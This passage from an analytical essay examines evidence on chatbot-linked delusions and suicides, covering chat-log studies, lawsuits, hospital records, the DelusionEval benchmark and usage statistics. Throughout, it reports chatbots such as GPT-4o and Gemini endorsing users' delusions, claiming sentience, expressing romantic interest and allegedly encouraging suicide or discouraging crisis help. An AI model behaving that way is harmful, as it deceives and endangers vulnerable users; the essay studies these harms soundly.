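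Every participant, or a relative, had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. Every log was therefore bound to contain some, and the study can't show how many users have such conversations. Measuring that would require a random sample of all chats. The study also isn't fully independent of the news reports, since some participants had already appeared in the press, and Moore and colleagues thank Brooks for helping them find people. Because it has no comparison group, such as equally heavy users who stayed well, it can't establish what caused anyone's delusions.

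Despite these limitations, the reports show that chatbots repeatedly claimed to be sentient and told these users that impossible ideas were true. In most cases where the chatbot could be identified, it was ChatGPT. This counts against the departure claim, although the sample is too biased to estimate how often such conduct occurs.

### How agreement could feed belief

Many researchers suspect a feedback loop in which the user suggests something false, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more confident and says something bolder, which the chatbot also agrees with. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the loop depends on the user's vulnerabilities and pattern of use as well as on the chatbot's sycophancy and invented facts. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), clinicians see a minority of users drift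 towards delusion over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point.

Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and an example with invented numbers shows why asking may make things worse. A man gives his theory a 1% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 99. He assumes the chatbot is three times as likely to approve of a correct theory as of a wrong one, so he triples the odds after each approval. After five approvals the odds are 243 to 99, and he is 71% confident. But if the chatbot would have approved either way, its answers contain no information about the theory, and he should still be at 1%. His only mistake is to treat five replies from the same agreeable chatbot as five independent opinions.

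Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for this loop in logs from the same 19 people. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, then built a statistical model to predict the next label from earlier ones. In the model, every delusional message gives later messages a push towards delusion, and the push fades:

push after *t* turns = *β* × ½^(*t*/*h*)

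Here *β* is the initial strength of the push and *h* is its half-life, the number of turns it takes to fall by half. The push is measured in log-odds, so a push of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds that a message endorses a delusion. The last column of the table can be calculated from the first two.

| Influence | Initial strength (*β*) | Half-life in turns (*h*) | Push after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
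| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 |

A delusional message from the user affects the chatbot strongly but briefly. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker at first but becomes the stronger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's earlier messages affect its own later ones for longest, and these effects accumulate because each new one begins before the last has faded. On average, this accumulated effect was nearly three times as large as any of the other three effects measured.

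That fits what happened to Brooks. Toner called chatbots "improv machines" because they base each reply on the conversation so far, and the conversation with Brooks gave ChatGPT a long story to continue. This also suggests that sycophancy is only part of the problem. A chatbot trained to flatter less could still keep defending a bad reply once it had written one. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover from a harmful message as well as whether it avoids writing one.

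To test for a loop, the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, which then predicted the messages significantly less well. This supports the loop, but more weakly than it may seem. With about 390,000 messages, even a slight improvement in prediction is statistically significant. The chatbot's messages could also help predict the user's without influencing them. If a user was becoming manic one evening, his messages would grow more delusional, and so would the chatbot's echoes of them. The labelling model also received the three preceding messages each time, so a delusional message could make it more likely to label the next one delusional, which would exaggerate short-term influence.

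These users might have become just as delusional whatever the chatbot wrote. An experiment could settle this, but it would be unethical to try to make people delusional for weeks. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting delusions often fails, so an agreeable chatbot isn't necessarily worse than an argumentative one. Brooks seems less likely to have become just as delusional regardless of the chatbot's replies, because he had no history of mental illness, kept asking whether he was wrong, and dropped the belief soon after another chatbot told him he was.

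### Psychiatrists and "AI psychosis"

Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis". A psychiatrist Klee interviewed objected to the phrase because delusions are only one possible part of psychosis, which can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought. Moore and colleagues say "AI delusions" for the same reason. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the existing evidence can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

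The phrase "AI psychosis" also makes AI sound like the cause. People with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century, as *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026) recounts, so a delusion about a chatbot isn't necessarily caused by one. Unlike a radio, though, a chatbot can reply to a user and affirm the delusion. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, Hudon and Stip (2025) take a middle position, treating the chatbot as a new source of stress that acts on an existing vulnerability, and describe such cases as rare.

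Individual case reports show how hard it is to separate a chatbot's effect from other causes. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, published excerpts of a chatbot supporting a man's delusions and contradicting medical advice, but as the title says, drugs had induced the episode. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her parents found thousands of messages going back three months. She also had a fever, a racing heart and total insomnia, so doctors had to look for a physical illness too. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed he was receiving coded messages from online media before he began spending most evenings with a chatbot.

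Adding such reports together can mislead. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) lists an expert commentary as "Case 21" and a review of other research as "Case 22" in its table of cases, though neither describes a new patient.

Hospital records are a better source than lawsuits or newspaper articles because clinicians write them to treat patients. According to Moore and colleagues, Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients in Denmark whose psychiatric notes suggested that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, October 2026) covered 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, then read the matching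 notes of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They found 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total, whose psychosis seemed to have worsened with chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

Seventeen of the first 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a larger proportion than among the patients with other mentions of AI. But 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new ones in a previously healthy person in only three, which would make someone like Brooks an exception.

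The 0.013% figure could be far too low, because it includes only cases where the patient mentioned the chatbot and the clinician wrote it down. It is also a share of patients at one medical centre, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's estimates, which are based on weekly users.

Clinicians named ChatGPT in their notes for 15 of the 28 cases. They recorded 24 of the 28 after GPT-4o came out, though that period covers only a little over half of the study. More people were using chatbots by then, and more clinicians knew to ask about them, so this pattern doesn't establish that GPT-4o was the cause. The other four cases may matter more, since they suggest that a few patients were already getting worse while using chatbots before GPT-4o came out.

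## Was GPT-4o an exception among flagship models?

Most ChatGPT cases with a known model involve GPT-4o. A defender of the departure claim could therefore say that serious harm did leave flagship models, apart from one faulty model that OpenAI has since retired. OpenAI made a similar point after the mother of Alice Carrier, a Montreal web developer who died by suicide in 2025, sued the company in June 2026. Hamit (2026), in *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*, reported that the company said the conversations took place on an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

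This defence works only if GPT-4o was much worse than other flagship models and serious cases are rare among people who used other models. Even then, GPT-4o would be a large exception, because it was the main model in the most widely used chatbot for almost 15 months.

### The suits that name GPT-4o

The lawsuits seem at first to support the defence. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs in the seven suits of November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings about its sycophancy. Later plaintiffs blame the same model. The family of Christian Faith Madison, who died in June 2025 aged 29, alleges that GPT-4o convinced her it was her God and that she had to die to fulfil a prophecy. OpenAI disputes this, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*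 (2026) describes another suit, in which a woman alleges that her ex-boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family and colleagues.

Two plaintiffs describe ChatGPT before and after GPT-4o arrived. Carrier's mother alleges that her daughter started using it in 2023 for technical problems and began discussing suicide with it the following year. She alleges that ChatGPT at first directed her daughter to emergency services, but discouraged her from using crisis lines after updates designed to make it sound more human. In Futurism's *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years Says ChatGPT Sent*, John Jacquez, a 34-year-old Californian, says he used ChatGPT like a search engine until GPT-4o made it feel like a friend. He entered hospital with psychosis in September 2024, seven months before the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT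 more flattering.

Each account compares the same person at two times, so differences between users can't explain the change. But the accounts come from people suing OpenAI, and both users had started discussing more personal subjects. Jacquez had schizoaffective disorder and three earlier hospital stays, although he says he had been stable since 2019.

GPT-4o would probably dominate the lawsuits even if its successors were just as dangerous. It was ChatGPT's default model for over a year, and families often sue long after a death, so cases about newer models have had less time to appear. Lawyers also have a reason to build cases around GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, says that coordinating the California cases will help it address claims about "GPT-4o's design and deployment". A new plaintiff who blames the same model is easy to add to that effort.

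Some of these plaintiffs don't accept that the danger ended with GPT-4o. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old with bipolar disorder, alleges that he attempted suicide after the model validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), he asks for safeguards to protect other users. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026), he also wants a court to order OpenAI to automatically end conversations about self-harm. He sued in July 2026, months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, so the order would apply to its successors.

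### Withdrawn, restored and retired

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users attached to the old model protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, according to Reuters.

This history makes GPT-4o look less like an accident that OpenAI corrected as soon as it could. The company already had a replacement that scored far better on its own sycophancy test, yet it kept selling access to GPT-4o for another six months. Revenue wasn't the only reason to do so, since suddenly removing a chatbot that people depend on can cause distress. But the users most eager to keep GPT-4o probably included some of those most attached to it.

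The overlap also makes later cases harder to classify. Austin Gordon died around the start of November 2025 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT (Cole, 2026, *Tell Everyone*). GPT-5 was then the default, but subscribers could still choose GPT-4o, so the date of his death doesn't show which model he was using.

### Routing, parental controls and age prediction

In September 2025 OpenAI said ChatGPT would start sending sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. It would do this whichever model the user had selected, so a subscriber who chose GPT-4o could receive a reply from a different model during a crisis.

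At the end of that month the company introduced parental controls. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, restrict features and hours of use, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs that the teenager may be in serious distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began introducing age prediction, which estimates from an account's behaviour whether its owner is under 18 and applies stricter settings if so.

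Each safeguard can fail in a predictable way. Routing does nothing if the software fails to detect distress. Parental controls protect only teenagers whose parents know about ChatGPT and have linked the accounts, and a teenager can open another, unlinked account. Age prediction will sometimes mistake a child for an adult.

There is little evidence of how much routing, parental controls or age prediction help. The fall in unsatisfactory replies that OpenAI reported in October 2025 came from its own tests of an updated model, so it doesn't measure the effect of any of these features. Liao and colleagues, who were independent of OpenAI, later found that GPT-5.5 did well in simulated crises, but they tested the product as a whole, so their results can't separate the effect of better training from that of routing. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of any of the three features on its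 own.

### Gemini, and a death after GPT-4o

The defence fails more directly if serious cases involve another flagship. Jonathan Gavalas, 36, died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after long conversations with Google's Gemini. His father, Joel, sued Google in March 2026. According to IBTimes UK, he alleges that Gemini encouraged Jonathan to plan a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport, then pressured him to take his own life when the plan failed. Jonathan allegedly believed he was on a secret mission to free a sentient AI that was his wife. Google has said that Gemini told Jonathan it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

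If the father is right, Gemini produced the same mixture of romance, claims of sentience and grand purpose that appears in the GPT-4o chat logs. That would be hard to explain as a fault in one OpenAI model. But this is only one case, and no court has tested the allegations. Google's reply resembles OpenAI's in the Raine case and has the same weakness, since a chatbot can make referrals and still give harmful replies.

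Mathias Habib's death is a better test of whether the danger ended when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. According to his parents' account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he had used ChatGPT occasionally for almost three years, for homework, hiking routes and classic cars. In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months it steered him towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way, although it had information about his age.

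At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. His parents say nobody alerted them in the 23 days before he died. They also allege that on the night he died, ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear after his death.

The family's public account doesn't name the model, but OpenAI had retired GPT-4o in February, so a later model almost certainly wrote the replies on 30 March and 22 April. OpenAI had also introduced all the safeguards described above by then, though not necessarily for every account. Parental alerts are meant for this situation, but neither LBCI nor the family's lawyers say whether his parents had linked their account to his.

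There is much less evidence of what ChatGPT wrote than in Raine's case. LBCI reports the question Habib asked on 30 March but not ChatGPT's answer. His lawyers say ChatGPT led him into these conversations "unprompted", which seems inconsistent with his choosing to read about Stoicism and ask about it. A discussion of Nietzsche isn't dangerous in itself, and ChatGPT could have scheduled a post without any indication of why he wanted it. According to his family, police found no history of mental illness or family conflict and identified the conversations as a contributing factor. If the police did conclude this, it is unusual support for a claim of causation, but both accounts of the investigation come from the side that is suing.

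Habib's case also differs from the typical GPT-4o suit. His parents describe a chatbot that kept developing a bleak line of thought with a child, and they don't allege that it told him he was a genius or a prophet. A company could greatly reduce flattery and still have this problem.

Mariah Hill and Garrett Works sued on 14 October 2026, the same day as Habib's parents. Tech Justice Law alleges that ChatGPT manipulated both for several months and caused psychosis. Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both are now recovering. The group gives neither the model nor dates in its announcement, so these two cases aren't yet evidence on whether GPT-4o was exceptional.

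| Case | Chatbot or model | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Jacquez | GPT-4o | First related hospital stay in September 2024 |
| Madison | GPT-4o | Died June 2025 |
| Lines | GPT-4o | Conversations in 2025 |
| Gavalas | Gemini | Died October 2025 |
| Gordon | ChatGPT, when GPT-4o and GPT-5 were both available | Died about the start of November 2025 |
| Habib | ChatGPT, almost certainly a later model by the end | January to April 2026 |
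| Hill and Works | ChatGPT, model not stated | Several months, dates not stated |

### The state lawsuits

State governments have sued over ChatGPT as a whole. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The state wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC, a US privacy group that supports the suit. Hamit reported that Florida also accuses the company of giving minors information related to self-harm and failing to flag messages involving school shooters.

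Eleven days later, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. The subpoena's subjects include sycophancy, advertising, methods of keeping users engaged, and the treatment of minors and older people, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). A subpoena demands records without alleging that the company broke the law, but those records could show whether OpenAI saw the same problems in later models.

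On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, the states all allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. Bernard and Hendrix describe a much wider set of complaints, including encouragement of delusions, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and the collection of children's data. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. They also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for the app.

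The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they don't amount to eight independent investigations. They also depend mainly on what OpenAI told the public, so a state could win by proving a safety claim false, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The suits' breadth shows that these officials don't think the problem is confined to GPT-4o, but it doesn't show how the models compare.

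Lawsuits over two mass shootings bear even less directly on sycophancy. The shootings took place at Florida State University in April 2025 and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. In the Canadian case, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months before the attack. Employees had debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold for doing so. These cases concern help with violence and when a company should report a user, and both problems could arise with a chatbot that doesn't flatter users.

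### Replaying real conversations

Individual cases can't show how GPT-4o compares with its rivals, because each involves one person and the circumstances differ. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave about 15 models the same real conversations and compared their replies.

They began with conversations from the earlier chat-log study, using those of 18 people who reported psychological harm. They removed names and cut the logs into overlapping excerpts of up to 20 messages. Software searched for excerpts that showed one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest, and eight researchers checked the candidates by hand. They kept 589 different excerpts.

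For each user message in an excerpt, a model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 then scored the reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question, and the researchers counted the reply as showing the behaviour if the score reached a set cutoff. They didn't add the new reply to the conversation, so at the user's next message the model again saw what the original chatbot had written. The final score is the percentage of a model's replies that showed the behaviour. Lower is better in every column below except the last.

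| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 40.8% | 47.7% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
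| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbot replies | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |

GPT-4o looks unusually bad among OpenAI's models. It endorsed delusions about twice as often as GPT-4 Turbo, the model before it, and about 30 times as often as GPT-5.4. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be due to chance. Across four delusion-related behaviours, GPT-4o scored 34.7 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6), and the result held whichever participant the researchers left out.

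But GPT-4o doesn't look exceptional next to other companies' flagships. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed delusions far more often than GPT-4o did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost as often. Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's leading model when Gavalas died, and the tests suggest it was quite capable of the behaviour his father alleges.

Moore and colleagues advise against comparing models from different developers because their release dates differ. This is a good reason not to rank the companies, but it is weaker support for the view that GPT-4o was uniquely faulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 are newer than GPT-4o, so their developers had more time to learn from its mistakes.

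The choice of conversations is a more serious problem. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and the researchers picked excerpts because they contained bad behaviour, which is why the bottom row is so high. Every other model therefore had to continue a conversation that a sycophantic chatbot had already shaped, and some might never have reached that point themselves. That history didn't make agreement inevitable, though, since GPT-5.4 was given the same messages and almost never endorsed a delusion.

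DelusionEval tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o through the API. ChatGPT users in spring 2025 had later versions, along with memory and OpenAI's system prompt. Those versions may have been worse, so DelusionEval can't rule out that GPT-4o was exceptional for a few months. It does suggest that the tendency was present well before the flattering update of April 2025.

GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, judged the replies, and OpenAI and Google helped fund the work. In earlier checks, GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of human raters about 80% of the time. It might favour a similar model such as GPT-5.4, but it rated OpenAI's older models harshly. Liao and colleagues tested newer models with invented users and also found a wide gap between OpenAI's and xAI's models, but they used an OpenAI judge too.

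The results allow a narrower version of the defence. ChatGPT's later models are much less likely to feed delusions in tests, so OpenAI may have fixed much of what was wrong with GPT-4o. That improvement doesn't extend to flagship models in general, and a low test score doesn't show that few people come to harm. The conversations came from only 18 people, and the self-harm results depend on six of them.

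GPT-5.4 also did worse in longer conversations. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies to the short excerpts, and in 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. The two figures cover somewhat different excerpts, because only long conversations had that many messages to add, and some of the failures may be replies where a warning would have been out of place. But a separate analysis, which allowed for the original chatbot's earlier behaviour, linked each extra 100 messages to a rise of about four percentage points in delusional behaviour and a similar fall in efforts to discourage harm, and many delusional spirals run far beyond 350 messages.

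## Does ChatGPT stand out only because it has more users?

Some Gemini and Grok models endorsed delusions more often than GPT-4o did in DelusionEval, yet most of the known cases involving flagship assistants are about ChatGPT. The obvious explanation is that ChatGPT has more users, since a product with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in many tragedies even if it is fairly safe.

The migration thesis's three claims all concern total harm, which is the amount of use multiplied by the rate of harm per unit of use. The departure claim is about the total on flagships, so pointing to ChatGPT's many users doesn't defend it. The composition claim compares totals across products over time, and the displacement claim compares them before and after a flagship tightened its rules. The rate shows which product is riskier to use, but it can't settle any of the three claims by itself.

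Totals and rates can also move in opposite directions. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 500 million in April 2025 to about 800 million by October. If the rate of harm per user had stayed the same, total harm would have risen by 60%. If OpenAI had cut that rate by 30% over those months, the total would still have risen by 12%.

### Users, days and hours

The usual user counts for ChatGPT and Character.AI cover different periods. OpenAI counts 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, while Character.AI has 20 million monthly users, according to its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, in The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 40, but this understates ChatGPT's lead because a monthly count includes people who visited only once that month. If half of Character.AI's monthly users visit in a given week, ChatGPT has 80 times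 as many weekly users.

The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had about 810 million monthly users in November 2025, according to *Gemini’s monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT*, from the Indian accountancy institute ICAI. That makes the month-to-month ratio 41. The estimate is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users because the two are so close. Sensor Tower's *State of AI Apps 2025 Audience Insights* found that the average user opened ChatGPT on about 13 days a month, so many people probably skip whole weeks. Sensor Tower may be counting a narrower group than OpenAI does.

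Character.AI's user count is uncertain too. Apptopia, another analytics firm, estimated that the app had only about 8 million monthly users, perhaps because it didn't count people who use the website. With that estimate, the monthly ratio is 101.

Daily figures are better because one firm estimated them for both products in the same way. In spring 2025, Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT had just over 55% of all daily users of AI apps and Character.AI had 1%, a ratio of about 55 to 1. The 1% is presumably rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 37 to 110.

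Accounting for time spent narrows the gap a great deal. Anand said Character.AI's users averaged 80 minutes a day, and Apptopia estimated two hours. ChatGPT's users averaged 16 minutes a day in the first half of 2025, according to Sensor Tower data in The Express Tribune's *GenAI apps double revenue to $1.87 billion, hit 1.7b downloads in 2025*. The average Character.AI user therefore spends 5 to 7.5 times as long chatting as the average ChatGPT user.

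That average doesn't show how heavily some people use ChatGPT. By June 2025, a tenth of its app users were spending half an hour or more a day on it, according to Apptopia. If ChatGPT has 55 times as many daily users as Character.AI, that tenth is more than five times Character.AI's whole daily audience.

The gap in use between ChatGPT and Character.AI is much smaller among teenagers. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. According to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, 59% said they had used ChatGPT and 9% said they had used Character.AI. The ratio is 6.6, far below the ratios for users of all ages.

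### Working the ratio through

Calculating a rate also requires a count of harms, and no official count exists. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) comes closest. It covers 71 news articles about 36 cases of suicide, psychosis or other psychiatric crisis linked to chatbots. ChatGPT featured in 51 of the articles and Character.AI in 10. All 10 Character.AI articles concerned minors, as did 11 of the 51 ChatGPT articles.

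Chung and colleagues warn that their percentages describe news coverage, not risk. The articles still show how much the answer depends on how exposure is measured. The last column below is ChatGPT's lead in exposure divided by its lead in articles. A figure of 8 means Character.AI had eight times as many articles as ChatGPT for the same amount of use.

| Measure of exposure | ChatGPT's exposure ÷ Character.AI's | Character.AI's relative rate of articles |
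|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, with 20 million for Character.AI | 41 | 8 |
| Monthly users, with 8 million for Character.AI | 101 | 20 |
| Daily app users | 55 | 11 |
| Daily hours, with 80 minutes for Character.AI | 11 | 2.2 |
| Daily hours, with 120 minutes for Character.AI | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| US teenagers who have used each (minors' articles only) | 6.6 | 6 |
| Teenagers' hours, with 80 minutes for Character.AI | 1.3 | 1.2 |
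| Teenagers' hours, with 120 minutes for Character.AI | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Character.AI looks between 6 and 20 times worse than ChatGPT per user, but at most about twice as bad per hour, and among teenagers the two are roughly level. The teenage rows are based on the assumption that teenagers spend as long on each product as other users do and return as often, which nobody has shown.

The counts are also crude. Several articles can cover one death, so Character.AI's ten articles may reflect a few well-known cases. The articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, but some of the deaths happened as early as 2023, when ChatGPT had far fewer users. Still, nothing in the table suggests that ChatGPT is much more dangerous than Character.AI for the same amount of use, and its larger audience is enough to explain why it dominates the coverage.

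Which row to use depends on the purpose. Dividing by users is better for someone deciding whether to let a child install an app, while dividing by hours is better for comparing what the chatbots write. Many of the worst conversations were very long, which is a reason to use hours, but doing so can hide part of the harm. If a companion app's design keeps a lonely teenager chatting for two hours instead of 16 minutes, the extra time is a result of the design, and treating it as neutral exposure ignores the product's responsibility for it.

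### Homework and heartbreak

An hour of geometry help from a chatbot isn't the same exposure as an hour of confiding in one. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) examined what 3,363 young Americans typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. Their parents had installed a monitoring app, Aura, whose keyboard recorded the text. The researchers grouped each child's messages by app and day, used a language model to label the themes of each group, and checked its labels against a set that people had coded by hand.

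People used companion apps mostly for role-play, including romantic and sexual role-play, and used ChatGPT mostly as a tool. On that evidence, most hours spent on ChatGPT carry little of the risk at issue, so the hourly comparison makes ChatGPT look safer than it is.

ChatGPT's size puts it ahead even in some uses that resemble those of companion apps. Of the 852 young people who chatted to any app as a friend, more than 450 did so with ChatGPT. Of the 417 who sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness, more than 250 did so with ChatGPT. Only romantic role-play was clearly more common on other products, with just over 100 of 497 users doing it on ChatGPT.

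These children had parents who paid to monitor them, so they may not be typical. Maheux and colleagues saw neither the chatbots' replies nor any effect on the children's health. They also counted a theme if it came up once in a day, so a single friendly remark to ChatGPT could count as much as an evening with a Character.AI persona. Even so, more teenagers in the study expressed distress to ChatGPT than to all the companion apps, at least for sadness and worry.

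### OpenAI's estimates of distress

OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted those percentages into numbers of people, using roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate people per week |
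|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The rows can't be added up, because one person may appear in all three. The signs are even rarer as a share of messages. About 0.05% contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% suggested heightened attachment, and 0.01% suggested psychosis or mania.

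To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing each kind of sensitive conversation and how ChatGPT should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and an automated system flags conversations that seem to fit them. OpenAI doesn't explain how the system identifies these conversations or how often it errs. It does say that catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false alarms, and that small changes in method can greatly change the estimates because such conversations are so rare.

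Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million users are planning suicide. A system that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else will flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15% of users, and nearly half of those will be false alarms. If instead 2,500 users are planning suicide and the system catches 60% of them with no false alarms, it will also flag 1,500 people. So when a system flags 0.15% of users, the true rate could be 0.10% or 0.25%.

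Even a perfect system would measure the user's state, not ChatGPT's effect on it. OpenAI would count someone who arrived already suicidal in the 1.2 million even if ChatGPT's answer helped. The figures could also miss a user who asked an innocent question and got a terrible answer. The attachment estimate comes closest to measuring an effect of the product, since people become attached to ChatGPT by using it. But it includes people with only potential signs of attachment, and strong attachment isn't always harmful.

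Multiplying the estimates by ChatGPT's published failure rate wouldn't give a reliable measure of harm. OpenAI measured that rate on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, which it picked because models were likely to fail on them. The October version of GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Applying the remaining 9% to 1.2 million people would give 108,000 bad replies a week, but OpenAI warns that these error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. For real traffic, it estimates that replies that fall short have decreased by 65%, without giving the starting rate, so nobody outside the company can work out how many remain.

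The figures also cover only one company in one month. Character.AI appears to have published nothing comparable, so the estimates can't show whether distress is more common on ChatGPT or on companion apps. They do show that ChatGPT has very many vulnerable users. Even a small failure rate among them would give many people bad replies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ChatGPT, a flagship chatbot, is largely free of serious harm.

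### Deaths that would have happened anyway

The number of suicides to expect among ChatGPT's users without any chatbot effect is the number of users multiplied by the suicide rate. National rates differ widely, and so do rates by age and sex, so take 10 deaths per 100,000 people a year as a round assumption:

800,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 deaths a year

That is about 1,500 a week. The annual figure would be 40,000 if the true rate among users is 5 per 100,000, and 120,000 if it is 15. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, the figure for Character.AI's 20 million monthly users would be 2,000 a year, though its users are mostly young and their rate may differ.

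The number of deaths is another reason not to treat OpenAI's 0.15% as a rate of harm. Even if all of the roughly 1,500 weekly deaths occurred among the 1.2 million people flagged for suicidal planning, about one in 800 of them would have died.

The lawsuits cover a tiny fraction of this expected number of suicides, so the fact that someone used ChatGPT before a suicide is almost no evidence by itself that ChatGPT contributed. But population statistics can't rule out harm either. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, 800 more people would die each year, far more than all the suits describe, and a 1% reduction would save as many. Either change would be too small to detect, given ordinary year-to-year variation and uncertainty about who the users are.

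### Which cases become public

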